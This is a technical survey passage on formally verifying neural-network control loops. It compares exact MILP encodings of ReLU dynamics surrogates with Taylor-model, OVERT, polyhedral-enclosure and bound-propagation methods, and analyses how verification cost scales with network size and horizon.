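One reason to replace a plant's equations with a ReLU network, even when the equations are good, is that the network makes the whole loop piecewise linear. A solver can then, in principle, give an exact answer to any safety question over a fixed number of steps.

### Why every fixed-horizon query has an exact answer

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. Conversely, a ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function, so *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) treats piecewise-linear dynamics and ReLU networks as equivalent.

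Composing two piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function. On each piece of the controller π, the action is an affine function of the state. Within that piece, the states that land in a given piece of the dynamics network f when paired with their actions are defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron. On that polyhedron, the step network is a composition of affine maps and is therefore affine. If π and f have 2 pieces each, the step network has at most 4, and T copies composed in sequence have at most 4^T. The scalar loop from the earlier sections has only two pieces, however many steps it runs.

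Like piecewise-linear functions, polynomials are closed under composition, although squaring a number T times gives a polynomial of degree 2^T. Piecewise-linear functions have the advantage that linear constraints and a finite number of either-or choices describe them exactly. The MILP encoding needs one binary variable per ReLU, not one per piece.

Once every choice is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which exact arithmetic can always solve if the coefficients are rational. There are finitely many combinations of choices, so the search must end. Akintunde and colleagues derive from this a sound and complete procedure for any fixed number of steps. The initial and unsafe sets also need flat sides. A user who wants to avoid a round obstacle has to enclose it in a polygon, and the solver may then report a collision in a corner of the polygon that lies outside the obstacle.

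Apart from rounding, any counterexample is a real trajectory of the model, because its states and actions satisfy every equation of the loop.

### Where sines and products break the argument

In a simple model of a car with speed v and heading θ, the next position is x + Δt·v·cos θ, which contains both a cosine and a product. Linear constraints with finitely many binary variables can describe only finite unions of polyhedra. Neither a cosine curve nor the surface z = x·y is such a union, so no MILP can represent this car exactly. Differential equations add another difficulty, because they often give no formula for the next state.

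An exact answer may still exist, because algorithms can decide any statement about real numbers built from additions, multiplications and comparisons, although they take far too long for most loops. Exponentials make exact answers harder to get. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that verifying a network with sigmoid activations, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), by itself is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild conditions on the weights and the input ranges.

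They also point to a weaker property, δ-decidability, which means that the problem becomes decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a small amount δ. This property holds for problems with sigmoids and many other smooth functions. In theory, then, exactness matters mainly for queries whose answer would change if the constraints changed slightly. MILP solvers can't settle those queries reliably either, because of their tolerances. For most users, it matters more whether the piecewise-linear form makes verification faster or the bounds tighter.

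### Tools that keep the curves

Many tools for analytic plants use Taylor models. For the sine of x between 0 and 1, the polynomial x − x³/6 needs an error margin of 0.0084:

x − x³/6 ≤ sin x ≤ x − x³/6 + 0.0084

The tool carries the polynomial and the margin through the plant's equations. Flow\*, an established tool of this type, also handles hybrid automata, which have one set of equations for each mode.

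Verisig uses Flow\* for the whole loop by turning the controller into differential equations, the reverse of turning the plant into a network. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, Verisig therefore introduces an artificial time t and solves

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), with g = 0.5 at t = 0

Verisig translates a network with L layers of N neurons into a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, then combines it with the plant. It represents each sigmoid σ(z) as the value at t = 1 of the function g(t) = σ(tz), which solves a differential equation. For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.881 at t = 1. This translation is exact, but Flow\* over-approximates the solutions of the resulting equations.

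Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and must first back up the opposite slope. The plant's equations contain a cosine, and the controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals. For 12 of them, Flow\* proved that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90, which took about three hours in total. It failed on the last interval, where a simulation scored only 88. In a second test, they divided the starting positions of a quadrotor with six state variables into 16 boxes. Flow\* proved in seven and a half hours that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path.

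In a comparison with Verisig, an MILP that approximates each sigmoid by line segments was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew in proportion to the number of layers.

CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, replaces the plant locally with a linear or polynomial approximation and adds an error set that covers the difference. It can pass the result to the next step as a polynomial zonotope, a set with curved sides. These sets follow a nonlinear plant more closely than boxes do, but each step still adds some error.

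Another approach ignores the form of the plant. Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), treat the loop as a black box and run it from chosen starting states. They bound the output between those states using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. They report average speed-ups of 37 to 768 times over three Taylor-model tools. However, their tool estimates the constant from the same runs and multiplies it by a safety factor. If the estimate is too low, the computed range can miss reachable states, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof based on the equations.

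### A straight-line bound on the sine

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, keep the plant's equations but enclose them in piecewise-linear bounds, so that an MILP solver can handle the result. Their algorithm first breaks each equation into functions of one variable. For example, it turns f = sin(x² + y − log z) into

a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, f = sin c

The line for c is already linear. For each of the others, OVERT computes piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. It shifts both factors of a product to make them positive, then rewrites the product as x·y = exp(log x + log y) so that only one-variable functions remain.

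Take y = sin x for x between 0 and 1, with two straight pieces in each bound. The curve bends downwards here, so its tangents lie above it. OVERT places tangents at the two ends:

y ≤ x and y ≤ 0.541x + 0.301

Lines between points on the curve lie below it. OVERT chooses the middle point that leaves the smallest area between the lines and the curve. At that point, the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line between the two ends, so cos x = sin 1, which gives x = 0.571. The lower bound is

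y ≥ 0.946x or y ≥ 0.7x + 0.14

All the numbers are rounded outwards to keep the bounds valid. Both upper inequalities hold over the whole interval, so they need no binary variable. Only one of the lower inequalities has to hold at any given x, so an MILP needs one binary variable for that choice.

The upper bound is at most 0.046 too high and the lower bound at most 0.017 too low. A single line from end to end would be up to 0.060 too low. Doubling the number of pieces usually divides the error by about four. OVERT also moves each bound slightly away from the curve to allow for rounding errors.

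In OVERT's pendulum benchmark, one step of 0.1 seconds changes the angular velocity ω to

ω′ = ω + 0.1·(2·sin θ + 8u)

where θ is the angle and u is the torque. With the bounds above, the sine at θ = 0.656 can be anywhere from 0.599 to 0.656. This leaves the next velocity uncertain by 0.011, even if the state and torque are known exactly. An MILP solver can pick a different value in this range at every step, so its counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the real equations don't allow it. Replaying the reported starting state through the original equations shows whether the violation is real.

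### Results with OVERT

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV's one-star method and with dReal, a δ-decision solver for nonlinear arithmetic. OVERT can compute the reachable sets or check directly whether the loop can violate the property. The benchmarks included a pendulum and TORA, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating weight. The pendulum controller had 50 ReLUs and the TORA controller had 75. Each tool had 12 hours.

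| Benchmark | Steps | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, direct query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | Timed out | 483 s, not proved | 99 s, proved | 77 s, proved |
| TORA | 15 | 12,655 s, proved | Timed out | 232 s, proved | 79 s, proved |

The comparison with NNV needs a caveat because NNV then supported only continuous-time loops, and the OVERT team had to add discrete-time support themselves. By step 8 of TORA, their version was tracking nearly 2 million sets. The dReal result is better evidence that δ-decidability doesn't guarantee a usable solver, since dReal timed out after 12 hours on a small pendulum loop.

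Direct queries were especially useful for the largest TORA controller, which had three layers of 100 ReLUs. Computing the reachable sets took more than 18 hours, while directly querying only the unsafe states took less than nine minutes.

In all these tests, Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%. They found that binary variables from the plant's bounds slowed the solver much less than those from the controller. This finding weakens the case for replacing a few sines with a network, because doing so would add neurons.

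### Polyhedral enclosures

Splitting a plant into one-variable functions produces many auxiliary variables, especially when the plant contains products. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) instead build a single enclosure for each state variable's update function. For the car's v·cos θ, they lay a grid over v and θ and store a lower and an upper value at every grid point. They then divide the grid into triangles and interpolate these values linearly inside each one. The MILP uses binary variables to select the triangle that contains the current state.

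They build the enclosure from OVERT's bounds on the cosine and a bound for the product. For z = x·y on a box, they can use four linear inequalities known as the McCormick envelope. One of them follows from the fact that (x − x_min)(y − y_min) is never negative:

z ≥ x_min·y + y_min·x − x_min·y_min

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the four inequalities are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x and z ≤ y. At x = y = 0.5 they allow any z from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Smaller grid cells reduce this error.

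The table compares the new method with OVERT and CORA. The last column shows how much larger by volume the new method's final set was than OVERT's. The unicycle is the car described above, with its controller running for 50 steps.

| Benchmark | State variables | Polyhedral enclosures | OVERT | CORA | Extra volume compared with OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
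| Cruise control | 6 | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 4.8 s | 2% |
| TORA | 4 | 562 s | 984 s | Not proved | 3% |
| Unicycle | 4 | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | Crashed | 59% |

The new method is nine times as fast as OVERT on cruise control and four times as fast on the unicycle. This is partly due to the shape of the enclosure, but the method also records which variables affect which updates and leaves irrelevant constraints out of each MILP. Without this step, cruise control took 186 seconds, longer than with OVERT.

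The loss of precision can become severe. On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, OVERT exceeded a three-hour limit when analysing three steps in one pass, while the new method stayed within the limit even for 20 steps. At 20 steps, however, the new method's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's.

The choice of controller can affect proof time more than whether the plant is piecewise-linear or given by equations. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with the same layer sizes, the proof took 2 seconds instead of 562.

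### Approximation errors in a ReLU surrogate

When a plant has known equations, a network trained to imitate them is called a surrogate. Using the surrogate makes an exact encoding possible again, but the solver's answer is then exact only for the surrogate. Sidrane and colleagues object that finding no counterexample in an approximate model doesn't rule out one in the original equations. Ivanov and colleagues raise the same doubt, and Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows.

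Small errors in the surrogate can grow quickly. If the surrogate is within 0.001 of the equations at every step, and the loop can enlarge the distance between two trajectories by up to 10% per step, the surrogate's trajectory can be off by about 0.1 after 25 steps and 1.2 after 50.

A proof can account for this error if the user has a guaranteed limit on it. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a ReLU network N to imitate a plant f and prove that

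‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every state x in the region

They then verify N with an added disturbance d, which can take any value up to size ε at any moment. If d equals f(x) − N(x) throughout, the disturbed network behaves exactly like the original plant. The verifier therefore covers every trajectory of the plant, and a safety proof for the disturbed network also holds for the plant. Their plants are differential equations, but the same argument works one discrete step at a time.

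To establish ε, they alternate between training and checking. An SMT solver looks for states where the error exceeds the limit, and they add each one it finds to the training data. Even with the surrogate, the solver has to reason about the original nonlinear equations, but it does so in a separate check that doesn't have to be repeated for each time step or controller.

Adding the disturbance also means that counterexamples are no longer guaranteed to be real. A counterexample may rely on values of d that never occur in the plant, just as one from an MILP with OVERT's bounds may rely on an impossible value for a sine. Abate and colleagues therefore describe their method as sound but not complete.

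The separate check is hard for large systems, and *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes it as the main bottleneck of the approach. The paper introduces a method that avoids computationally demanding SMT solvers and handles systems with up to seven dimensions.

This objection doesn't apply if engineers trained the dynamics network on recordings because they had no usable equations. With no equations to compare the network with, a verifier can use it without an extra error margin. The exact encoding is therefore most valuable when the network is the only model available, though the verifier's result doesn't show whether the network matches the machine.

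### How many pieces an accurate network needs

A piecewise-linear function needs about 38 pieces to stay within 0.001 of the sine over a full turn, even with the best breakpoints. A network with one input and one hidden layer needs a separate ReLU for each breakpoint, and training is unlikely to put them all in the best places. OVERT has to cover only the angles that the pendulum can have at the current step. If these lie between 0 and 1 radian, five or six pieces give the same accuracy.

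This overstates the surrogate's disadvantage in small regions, where most of its ReLUs are stable and need no binary variable. Even there, the surrogate may have more pieces left than a direct bound has.

For functions of several variables, a network may need fewer pieces than a regular grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Abate and colleagues train a ReLU network to find a better division of the state space, since its regions can vary in size and have boundaries at any angle. The number of regions matters because, they note, tools for hybrid automata rarely handle more than about a hundred modes.

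ReLUs aren't always the best choice. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) also considers networks that are constant on each region and networks with smooth nonlinearities. Piecewise-constant networks are easier to analyse than piecewise-linear ones but usually need more regions for the same accuracy. Smooth networks may need fewer regions and be harder to analyse.

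A dynamics network with tanh activations can't be encoded exactly in an MILP, for the same reason a sine can't, and it may contain hundreds of tanh units. OVERT can bound each one with piecewise-linear functions. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a pendulum controller with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons. They found that the computed sets closely matched simulations, but they don't expect the method to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks. ReLUs are therefore a better choice when training a model that will be verified with MILP.

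### Bound propagation narrows the difference

Exact encodings matter less for tools that relax every nonlinear operation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that existing bound-propagation software accepts trigonometric functions as well as ReLUs and sigmoids. Such a tool can bound a sine in the plant between two lines, just as it bounds a ReLU in the controller. The loop is still a single graph, so the tool keeps the dependence between state and action without a dynamics network.

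These tools usually relax an equation one operation at a time, which can give loose bounds when several variables interact. CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, adds a single relaxation for a function of several variables. It starts with a polyhedral enclosure and draws one plane below it and another above. An optimiser adjusts the slopes of the planes, as with the lower slopes in α-CROWN. CLIPPER shifts each plane until it clears all the stored grid values, so the bounds are valid for any slopes. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER divides the grid and fits new planes to each part.

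ReLU networks still have one advantage here, because splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, while a sine stays nonlinear however finely its range is split. But when a property holds with some margin, splitting the input box also works for smooth plants.

### The same plant in both forms

In one direct comparison, Abate and colleagues verified standard nonlinear systems with Flow\* on the original equations and with SpaceEx, a tool for linear hybrid automata, on neural abstractions of those equations. The two approaches performed comparably. The abstractions also worked on equations whose slope becomes infinite at some points, which Flow\* can't handle. This is an advantage, but only for an unusual class of plants. The systems had no separate neural controller, and the comparison changed both the tool and the form of the model, so it doesn't isolate the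 effect of the model's form.

The cruise control experiment described earlier used the same controller for every version of the plant, and NNV analyzed the version given by equations far faster than the one given by a nonlinear neural ODE. However, the neural ODE described continuous motion and lacked the exact piecewise-linear encoding that a discrete-time ReLU model would have.

The LSNC-ReLU quadrotor benchmark is closer to the case of interest. Ladner and colleagues explain that its dynamics network replaces the general nonlinear dynamics of earlier work, leaving ReLUs as the only nonlinearity in the loop. Tools that can't handle sines can therefore be used on the benchmark. To measure the effect on speed and precision, one would have to run the same tools on the quadrotor's original equations with the same controller, and account for the work of bounding the surrogate's error.

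## How the cost grows with the dynamics network

A more accurate dynamics network usually needs more ReLUs, and the unrolled network repeats all of them at every step. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle to verifying neural feedback loops. In their view, solvers that search through cases don't scale to large networks, while methods that propagate bounds lose too much precision. The dynamics network's share of the computation depends on the method and on what else grows with the network.

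### Binary variables and linear pieces

Let n_c be the number of ReLUs in the controller and n_f the number in the dynamics network. An exact encoding of T steps needs up to

T(n_c + n_f)

binary variables, which allow at most 2 to that power combinations. With 100 ReLUs in each network, 30 steps need 6,000 binary variables, and the number of combinations has 1,807 digits. Doubling the dynamics network alone raises the count to 9,000 variables.

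Most of these combinations contradict themselves, because a few state variables determine the input of every ReLU. Suppose that each network has a single hidden layer and the state has four variables. Each controller ReLU switches between its two pieces along a flat boundary in the state space. N flat boundaries cut an n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N boundaries. For N = 100 and n = 4, this is 4.1 million. The controller is affine on each region, so within a region the ReLUs of the dynamics network also have flat boundaries, and they can cut it into another 4.1 million pieces. The step network therefore has at most about 17 trillion linear pieces, while its 200 binary variables have about 10^60 combinations.

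Widening the dynamics network to 200 ReLUs multiplies the number of combinations by 2^100, but the limit on the number of pieces by only 16. That limit covers only one step, and each further step multiplies it by the same factor. With a fixed number of state variables and layers, the number of pieces grows at most as a power of the width, but it can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Why only unstable ReLUs matter

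A solver has to branch only on unstable ReLUs. If one in ten of the 6,000 ReLUs above is unstable, 600 binary variables remain.

For a ReLU in the first hidden layer, stability is easy to check. Let its input be w·x + b, and let the states form a box with centre c and half-widths r₁, r₂ and so on. The input then lies between

w·c + b − (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …) and w·c + b + (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …)

and the ReLU is unstable if these limits have opposite signs. Take the input x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.3 and a box centred on the origin. With half-widths of 0.1, the input lies between −0.45 and −0.15, so the ReLU is always off. With half-widths of 0.3, it lies between −0.75 and 0.15, so the ReLU is unstable.

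A longer horizon can have the same effect as a larger initial set. If the computed box starts with half-widths of 0.1 and grows by 10% per step around the same centre, this ReLU becomes unstable after eight steps. Loose bounds alone can make the box grow, so this can happen even if the real states never come near the ReLU's boundary. Each newly unstable ReLU loosens the bounds further, which can make others unstable. In a loop that contracts, the box may shrink and ReLUs can become stable again, unless the equilibrium lies on a boundary, as 0 does in the scalar loop.

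A wider dynamics network has more boundaries. If they are spread evenly through the state space, the number that cross a given box grows in proportion to n_f.

Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses a program called Relusplitter to make some of a network's stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function the network computes. The property to verify stays the same but becomes harder to prove, and the benchmark allows three times as long for the rewritten networks. Two dynamics networks that make identical predictions can therefore differ greatly in verification time.

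### The cost of linear bounds

Bound propagation uses no binary variables, so its computational complexity scales differently. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives the complexity of CROWN as order k²N³ for a network with k layers of N neurons each.

The formula follows from the need for pre-activation bounds. To bound the N neurons in layer i, the verifier carries an N × N table of coefficients back through i layers, and each layer requires a matrix multiplication of about N³ operations. Over all k layers, this takes 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 multiplications, which is of order k².

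If the step network has k layers, T copies have kT layers. Analysing them in one pass takes time of order T²k²N³, compared with Tk²N³ for going step by step. For a step network with four layers and a horizon of 50 steps, one pass takes 20,100 matrix multiplications, while the step-by-step analysis takes 500. A tool that reruns the one-pass analysis from scratch for every horizon from 1 to T takes time of order T³, so keeping the bounds on earlier layers saves time. The time needed to solve linear programs can grow even faster, as in the 161.3-second cart-and-pole test described earlier.

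The formula assumes all layers are equally wide, but the copies in an unrolled network pass information only through the state, which may have just four or six entries. If each network has one hidden layer, the wide layers connect only through narrow ones. The number of operations per layer then falls from N³ to about nN², where n is the number of state variables, provided the tool doesn't multiply the narrow matrices together first.

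Jafarpour and colleagues apply CROWN only to the controller and handle the plant's equations separately. When the plant is also a network, its layers count towards k. If the controller and the dynamics network each have two hidden layers, combining them doubles k and roughly quadruples the computation needed to bound one step.

### Width, depth, horizon and state dimension

The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity while the others stay fixed. Width and depth refer to both networks together. The last column gives the number of boxes if the verifier cuts every side of the initial box into the same number of parts.

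| What doubles | Binary variables | Cost of bounds, one pass | Cost of bounds, step by step | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | × 2 | × 8 | × 8 | Unchanged |
| Depth | × 2 | × 4 | × 4 | Unchanged |
| Horizon | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 | Unchanged |
| State variables | Unchanged | Little changed | Little changed | Squared |

In practice these effects occur together. Deeper networks and longer horizons loosen the bounds, so the verifier has to split the box into smaller parts. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that this splitting can take exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case. A plant with more state variables also usually needs a larger dynamics network.

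The experiments by Wu and colleagues show how quickly the number of cells can grow. For each task, they set a cell size at which the verifier stops splitting. If that size is the width of a cell, covering the whole initial set with the smallest cells would take 12,800 cells for a car with three state variables, 102,400 for a car with four, 84 million for a planar quadrotor with six, and 11 quadrillion for a 3D quadrotor with twelve.

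No verifier can process that many cells, so Wu and colleagues first split the variables that appear in the safety constraints, such as position and angle. They then choose further splits using the gradient of a penalty for touching the unsafe set. For the 3D quadrotor, splitting only the three position coordinates to the smallest size gives about 164,000 cells.

The size of the input set can matter more than the size of the network. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and for some of its properties only one pixel can change. The LSNC-ReLU quadrotor network is tiny, but its queries cover whole rings of states around the equilibrium, and PyRAT and NNV proved none of its properties.

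### GPU memory

Li and colleagues blame the poor scaling of MILP and SMT methods partly on their limited use of graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly and for many boxes at once. The top tools in the 2026 contest combined GPU-based bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

Memory limits the number of boxes in a batch. Two N × N tables of coefficients, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds, take 8N² bytes per box in 32-bit arithmetic. With 100 neurons per layer, this is 80 kilobytes, so the 24 gigabytes on the larger of the contest's two GPUs could hold tables for about 300,000 boxes. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it is 8 megabytes, and only about 3,000 boxes fit. The true limits are lower because the verifier also stores weights, slopes and other intermediate results.

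A GPU with spare capacity can process a wider layer in almost the same time as a narrower one, so measured times for small networks can grow much more slowly than N³. Once memory is full, the verifier has to use smaller batches.

Training a controller on its verified bounds needs much more memory. To compute how the weights affect the bounds, the program has to keep the intermediate results of the whole bounding calculation. Wu and colleagues found that for long horizons this takes more memory than a typical GPU has.

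### Training controllers for longer proofs

Wu and colleagues train controllers to perform a task and be easy to verify for as many steps as possible. They approximate each plant with a ReLU dynamics network, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the unrolled loop.

The first is a curriculum, a training schedule that gets harder over time. In phase k, the verifier looks for cells of initial states whose computed set at step k touches the unsafe set. Training adjusts the controller until no such cells remain or a limit on the number of attempts is reached. The training loss includes a penalty for unsafe bounds. If one state variable has to avoid the interval from a to b, and its computed range is [x_lo, x_hi], the penalty is

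max(x_hi − a, 0) · max(b − x_lo, 0)

For an unsafe interval from 2 to 3 and a computed range from 1.8 to 2.3, this is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Training can reduce it by moving the trajectories away from the obstacle or by tightening the bounds. Improving step k can make an earlier step unsafe, so the program also stores cells that came close to the unsafe set and keeps training on them.

The second part is to analyse the horizon in windows of several steps, as described earlier, and adjust the controller using only the last window. The memory needed then depends on the length of that window, not of the whole horizon. Wu and colleagues timed 20 rounds of training on a single cell, with and without windows.

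| Task | One pass, 5 steps | One pass, 10 steps | One pass, 20 steps | Windows, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 9.6 s | 38.1 s | 185.5 s | 24.8 s |
| Vehicle avoidance | 14.1 s | 47.6 s | 187.1 s | 25.5 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.8 s | 35.8 s | 152.1 s | 19.6 s |

Going from 5 to 20 steps in one pass multiplied the time by 19, 13 and 17. These factors are close to the 16 predicted by the T² rule, even though the times include training. The rule fails for the 3D quadrotor, where going from 5 to 8 steps raised the time from 31 to 404 seconds, a factor of 13 instead of the predicted 2.6. The number of layers can't explain this, but memory may, since with windows the time rose only to 50 seconds.

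The third part uses several controllers. After the curriculum, some cells may still lack a proof. The program groups these cells by type of violation, for example by which obstacle the computed set touches, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a controller with a proof. The vehicle then selects its controller based on its initial state.

The table shows the results and the number of ReLUs in each dynamics network, which are always split equally between two layers. A horizon counts only if the proof covers every initial state. The baselines are six existing methods for training safe controllers.

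| Task | State variables | ReLUs in f | Steps proved | Best baseline | Cells proved with one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 100% |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 | 99.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 97.6% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 | 96.9% |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 74.7% |

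The quadrotor models advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps cover one second and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. In simulations from 10 million sampled starting states, the new controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps of each task, far longer than the proved horizons. A certificate checked on one step could in principle cover the remaining time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a certificate but consider it more practical to obtain.

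### What these horizons say about network size

The fall from 80 steps to 15 may have causes other than a larger dynamics network, because the number of state variables, the obstacles, the initial set and the controller also change from task to task. The planar quadrotor has the smallest dynamics network, but its proofs are no longer than those for vehicle avoidance.

The verified horizon depends on the training method. On lane following, it ranged from 7 steps for some baselines to 80 for the new method. The requirement to cover every initial state exaggerates this difference. One baseline was verified for 80 steps on 99.8% of its cells, but a few difficult cells limited its horizon to 7.

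Some of the baselines have short verified horizons because their controllers are unsafe, not because the verification is weak. On vehicle avoidance, between 6% and 12% of the sampled starting states led to a violation within 50 steps, so no verifier could have proved those controllers safe for 50 steps from the whole initial set. On the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, by contrast, one baseline was safe for 50 steps from 99.7% of the sampled states, yet the verifier couldn't prove it safe for 50 steps from any cell. Loose bounds must explain most of that gap.

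The five-step training times weakly suggest that cost grows with the width of the dynamics network. They rise from 8.8 to 9.6, 14.1 and 30.9 seconds as its layers widen from 6 to 8, 10 and 16 neurons. The times don't follow the number of state variables, since the planar quadrotor has six and is the fastest. But there are only four data points, and the tasks differ in other ways. The networks are also tiny. Even the 80-step unrolled network contains only 1,280 ReLUs from the dynamics network, fewer than many learned robot models have in a single copy.

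### Experiments that change only the dynamics network

The clearest scaling data comes from planning, where an optimiser chooses the actions directly. The unrolled network contains only copies of the dynamics network and takes the actions as inputs, so no controller network affects the result.

*BaB-ND* (2024) compares a branch-and-bound planner with the MILP method from *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023). In the test, a robot pushes a T-shaped object into position, and the planners are run on 36 combinations of model size and horizon. The test leaves out the obstacles and scores only the final state to make the problems easier for the MILP solver. Even so, within 300 seconds the solver found the best plan in only 6 cases, a worse plan in 3, and no plan in the other 27.

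The new planner handled a dynamics network with more than 500,000 parameters over 20 steps. A network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons has about that many parameters, and encoding it exactly over 20 steps would need up to 30,000 binary variables. When the dynamics network grew more than 50-fold, from about 9,000 parameters, the time for splitting and bounding rose only slightly, while the time for sampling plans rose in proportion to the network's size.

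However, the planner reaches this scale by giving up guaranteed bounds. It runs the dynamics network on sampled actions and uses the smallest and largest inputs at each neuron as its pre-activation bounds. This avoids the k² growth in computation, but the samples can miss part of the range. For example, if a neuron's sampled inputs lie between 0.02 and 0.9, the planner treats its ReLU as always on, even if another action would make the input negative. The planner also stops its backward passes early and evaluates them with these sampled ranges. A wrong bound may only lead to a worse plan when planning, but it could hide a collision during verification.

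*Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* likewise takes its neuron bounds from recorded data. Its main idea is to remove most of the ReLUs from the dynamics network so that an MILP solver can find the best plan quickly. This could also help verification, provided the smaller model remains accurate and the bounds are guaranteed.

Wei and Liu's timings, mentioned earlier, also come from a single plant and task (path following without safety constraints), but with a one-step horizon. Doubling the number of ReLUs multiplied the time by 2.3, and a third network took 1.24 seconds.

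The follow-up, *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, made the dynamics network deeper. Solving the exact MILP then took much longer. A guaranteed approximation of the network was 10 to 100 times faster per step, but its predictions were less accurate. The safety index, which the program computes once before the vehicle starts, took 19.4 hours instead of 4.6.

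| Experiment | Dynamics network | Horizon | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Liu, MILP | 100 ReLUs | 1 step | 0.36 s | Optimal action |
| Wei and Liu, MILP | 200 ReLUs | 1 step | 0.84 s | Optimal action |
| *Real-Time Safe Control*, approximation | Several depths | 1 step | 10 to 100 times less than MILP | Larger prediction errors |
| *BaB-ND*, MILP | Several sizes | Several | Limit of 300 s | 6 optimal, 3 suboptimal, 27 without a plan |
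| *BaB-ND*, new planner | Over 500,000 parameters | 20 steps | Bounding time rises slowly with size | Plans found, no guaranteed bounds |

None of these experiments proves that a closed loop with a fixed controller is safe. There appears to be no published experiment from 2026 or earlier that proves this over many steps while changing only the size of the dynamics network. Recent work has focused more on using reachability during training. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses certified training for both the dynamics network and the controller. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a controller using a learned dynamics network's reachable sets, enlarged by a statistical error margin. Its safety guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

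Retraining one dynamics network at several sizes would not be enough to fill the gap, because each network would make slightly different predictions, which would also change the safety margin and the computed sets. An experiment could allow for this by using the same controller and initial set throughout, training several networks of each size to similar accuracy, and reporting the number of unstable ReLUs at each step. A tool like Relusplitter allows a stricter test, because it can make a dynamics network harder to verify without changing any trajectory of the loop.

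## Neural differential equations as plant models

The dynamics networks in the previous sections predict the state one fixed time step ahead. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) instead predicts how fast the state is changing at the current instant:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where f is a neural network. A program finds later states by integrating f over time, so the model also describes what happens between samples. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues add that neural ODEs can handle data recorded at irregular intervals.

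A digital controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action u until the next reading. For an interval of length δ that begins in state x₀, the step map is

g(x₀) = x₀ + ∫ f(x(t), π(x₀)) dt, with t running from 0 to δ

Even if f and π are finite ReLU networks, g usually isn't one. If it were, a verifier could copy it and proceed as before.

### Why the step map is curved

A plant with one state variable and no controller is enough to show this:

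f(x) = −1 − ReLU(x)

Below zero, the state falls at a rate of 1. Above zero it falls faster, at a rate of 1 + x. A positive starting state x₀ follows the curve (1 + x₀)e⁻ᵗ − 1, reaches zero at time ln(1 + x₀), and then falls at the constant rate. After one second, the state is

g(x₀) = x₀ − 1, if x₀ ≤ 0

g(x₀) = ln(1 + x₀) − 1, if 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ e − 1

g(x₀) = (1 + x₀)/e − 1, if x₀ ≥ e − 1

The middle piece is a logarithm, which no finite ReLU network can represent exactly. The outer pieces are straight because those trajectories stay on one side of zero for the whole second. While no ReLU in f switches, f is affine, so the state after a fixed time is an affine function of the starting state. The middle piece is curved because its trajectories cross a ReLU's boundary at a time that depends on where they started.

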